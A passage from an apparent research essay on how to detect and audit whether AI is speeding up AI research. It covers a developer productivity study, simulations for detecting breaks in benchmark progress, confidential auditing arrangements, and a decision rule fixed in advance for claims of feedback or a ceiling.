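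By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. To find out how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% after adoption while coworkers' output rises by 10%, the method attributes only the difference to AI.

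Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. On a logarithmic scale, this is about half of the total increase. The other half followed a company-wide trend, which could include some effects of AI, such as better models reaching everyone at once.

The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with use, so a trial lasting a few weeks could have missed most of the gain. But developers who produce more code also accumulate more use of AI, so He and colleagues treat the later growth as an association rather than a measured effect of practice. They also didn't control who adopted AI or when, and their estimates of the average effect ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method.

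Their check using a fake model release is worth copying. They tried to measure the effect of each new AI model by looking for jumps in output after its release, then repeated the analysis with a fake release in August 2025. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from that of the general rise in AI use.

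The study doesn't measure what the extra code achieved. Pull requests grew larger, so developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reversals would not reveal defects that take longer to appear.

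The company sells customer-support software, so its results are also weak evidence about AI research. An AI company could make the same comparison between early and late adopters but measure computing power saved instead of pull requests. It should not make that measure a target for staff, because they might then concentrate on whatever improved it most easily.

### How soon an acceleration could be detected

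In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated how quickly an analyst could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, estimated each model's capability from its scores, and fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the most capable models, using the data to estimate the date of the break. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

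With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the chance of a real acceleration were 20% and the method never missed one, a detection would raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

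On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. Applied strictly, its twofold threshold would not have triggered an alarm, but a slightly lower one would have.

The 13-reading test takes years because it is designed to detect a more gradual change and allows fewer false alarms. With B at 0.3, the growth rate doubles only after output has risen tenfold. A company could use the quick method to decide when to look more closely, and base its conclusions on the slow one.

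### Confidential data and independent checks

Companies will not publish all of these records. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of data on efficiency gains as low to moderate. They rate data on research headcount and performance as moderate to high, because details of pay and goals could cause conflict among staff or reveal a company's strategy. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry.

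Totals across companies could show a false acceleration if the companies grow at different steady rates, as farming and industry do in Hanson's model. An auditor should therefore estimate B for each company before combining the results.

A company can hide the size of its research programme by setting the first reading of each series to 100. This does not weaken the test, because the growth rates and B stay the same. The company could also give an independent auditor the full records and agree in advance which estimates and error ranges the auditor will publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, which shows why this agreement should come before the results.

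The company that He and colleagues studied supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing. The researchers published their statistical code, but the data remain private. An auditor of AI research should also repeat a random sample of training runs and check that the company has included failed runs. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) calls for access to AI companies' training logs and proposes testing methods on synthetic data. The auditor could publish such data so that outsiders can check whether the code detects feedback or a ceiling when either is present.

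Public code can provide a partial check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and finds traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. This figure is a lower limit, because AI can write code without leaving a trace. Private research code may follow a different pattern.

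### A decision rule fixed in advance

Before collecting the first reading, the company and the auditor should publish the main output measure, the length of the study, the statistical model and a rule such as the following.

| Conclusion | Required result |
|---|---|
| Feedback | In the experiments, better AI speeds up research while staff and computing power stay fixed, and the 95% range for the effect is above zero |
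| Self-sustaining feedback | The experiments show feedback. The 95% range for B is also above zero after subtracting the effects of added staff and computing power, and the fitted curve forecasts the final year better than steady growth with a break |
| Ceiling | The 95% range for K has a finite upper limit at every scale measured, and a saturating curve forecasts the final year better than growth that slows without a ceiling |
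| Neither | Any other result |

For self-sustaining feedback, the analyst has to subtract the effects of added staff and computing power, using the sizes measured in the experiments.

The product of the three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' formula estimates the strength of the feedback loop, which gives a second check on whether the feedback is self-sustaining. If each number has an independent error of 20%, the estimate would have to be about 2 before its 95% range excluded the threshold of 1.

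Slowing growth alone does not count as a ceiling. A study can find both feedback and a ceiling if AI speeds up research on a set of methods that is approaching a limit.

A result of "neither" should include the range of B that the data still allow. If the true B is zero, the 13-reading study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a B of 0.3, but it usually would not rule out 0.1. Weak feedback would then still be possible, so the result would not be evidence that growth is exponential.

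Only the final analysis, run on its planned date, should decide the conclusion, unless the rule sets stricter thresholds for earlier tests. An analyst who tests evenly accumulating data at five points, using the 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Early results can still prompt a check of the records. If the company changes the output measure without an overlap, or withholds failed runs from the auditor, the conclusion should be "neither", however clear the curve looks.
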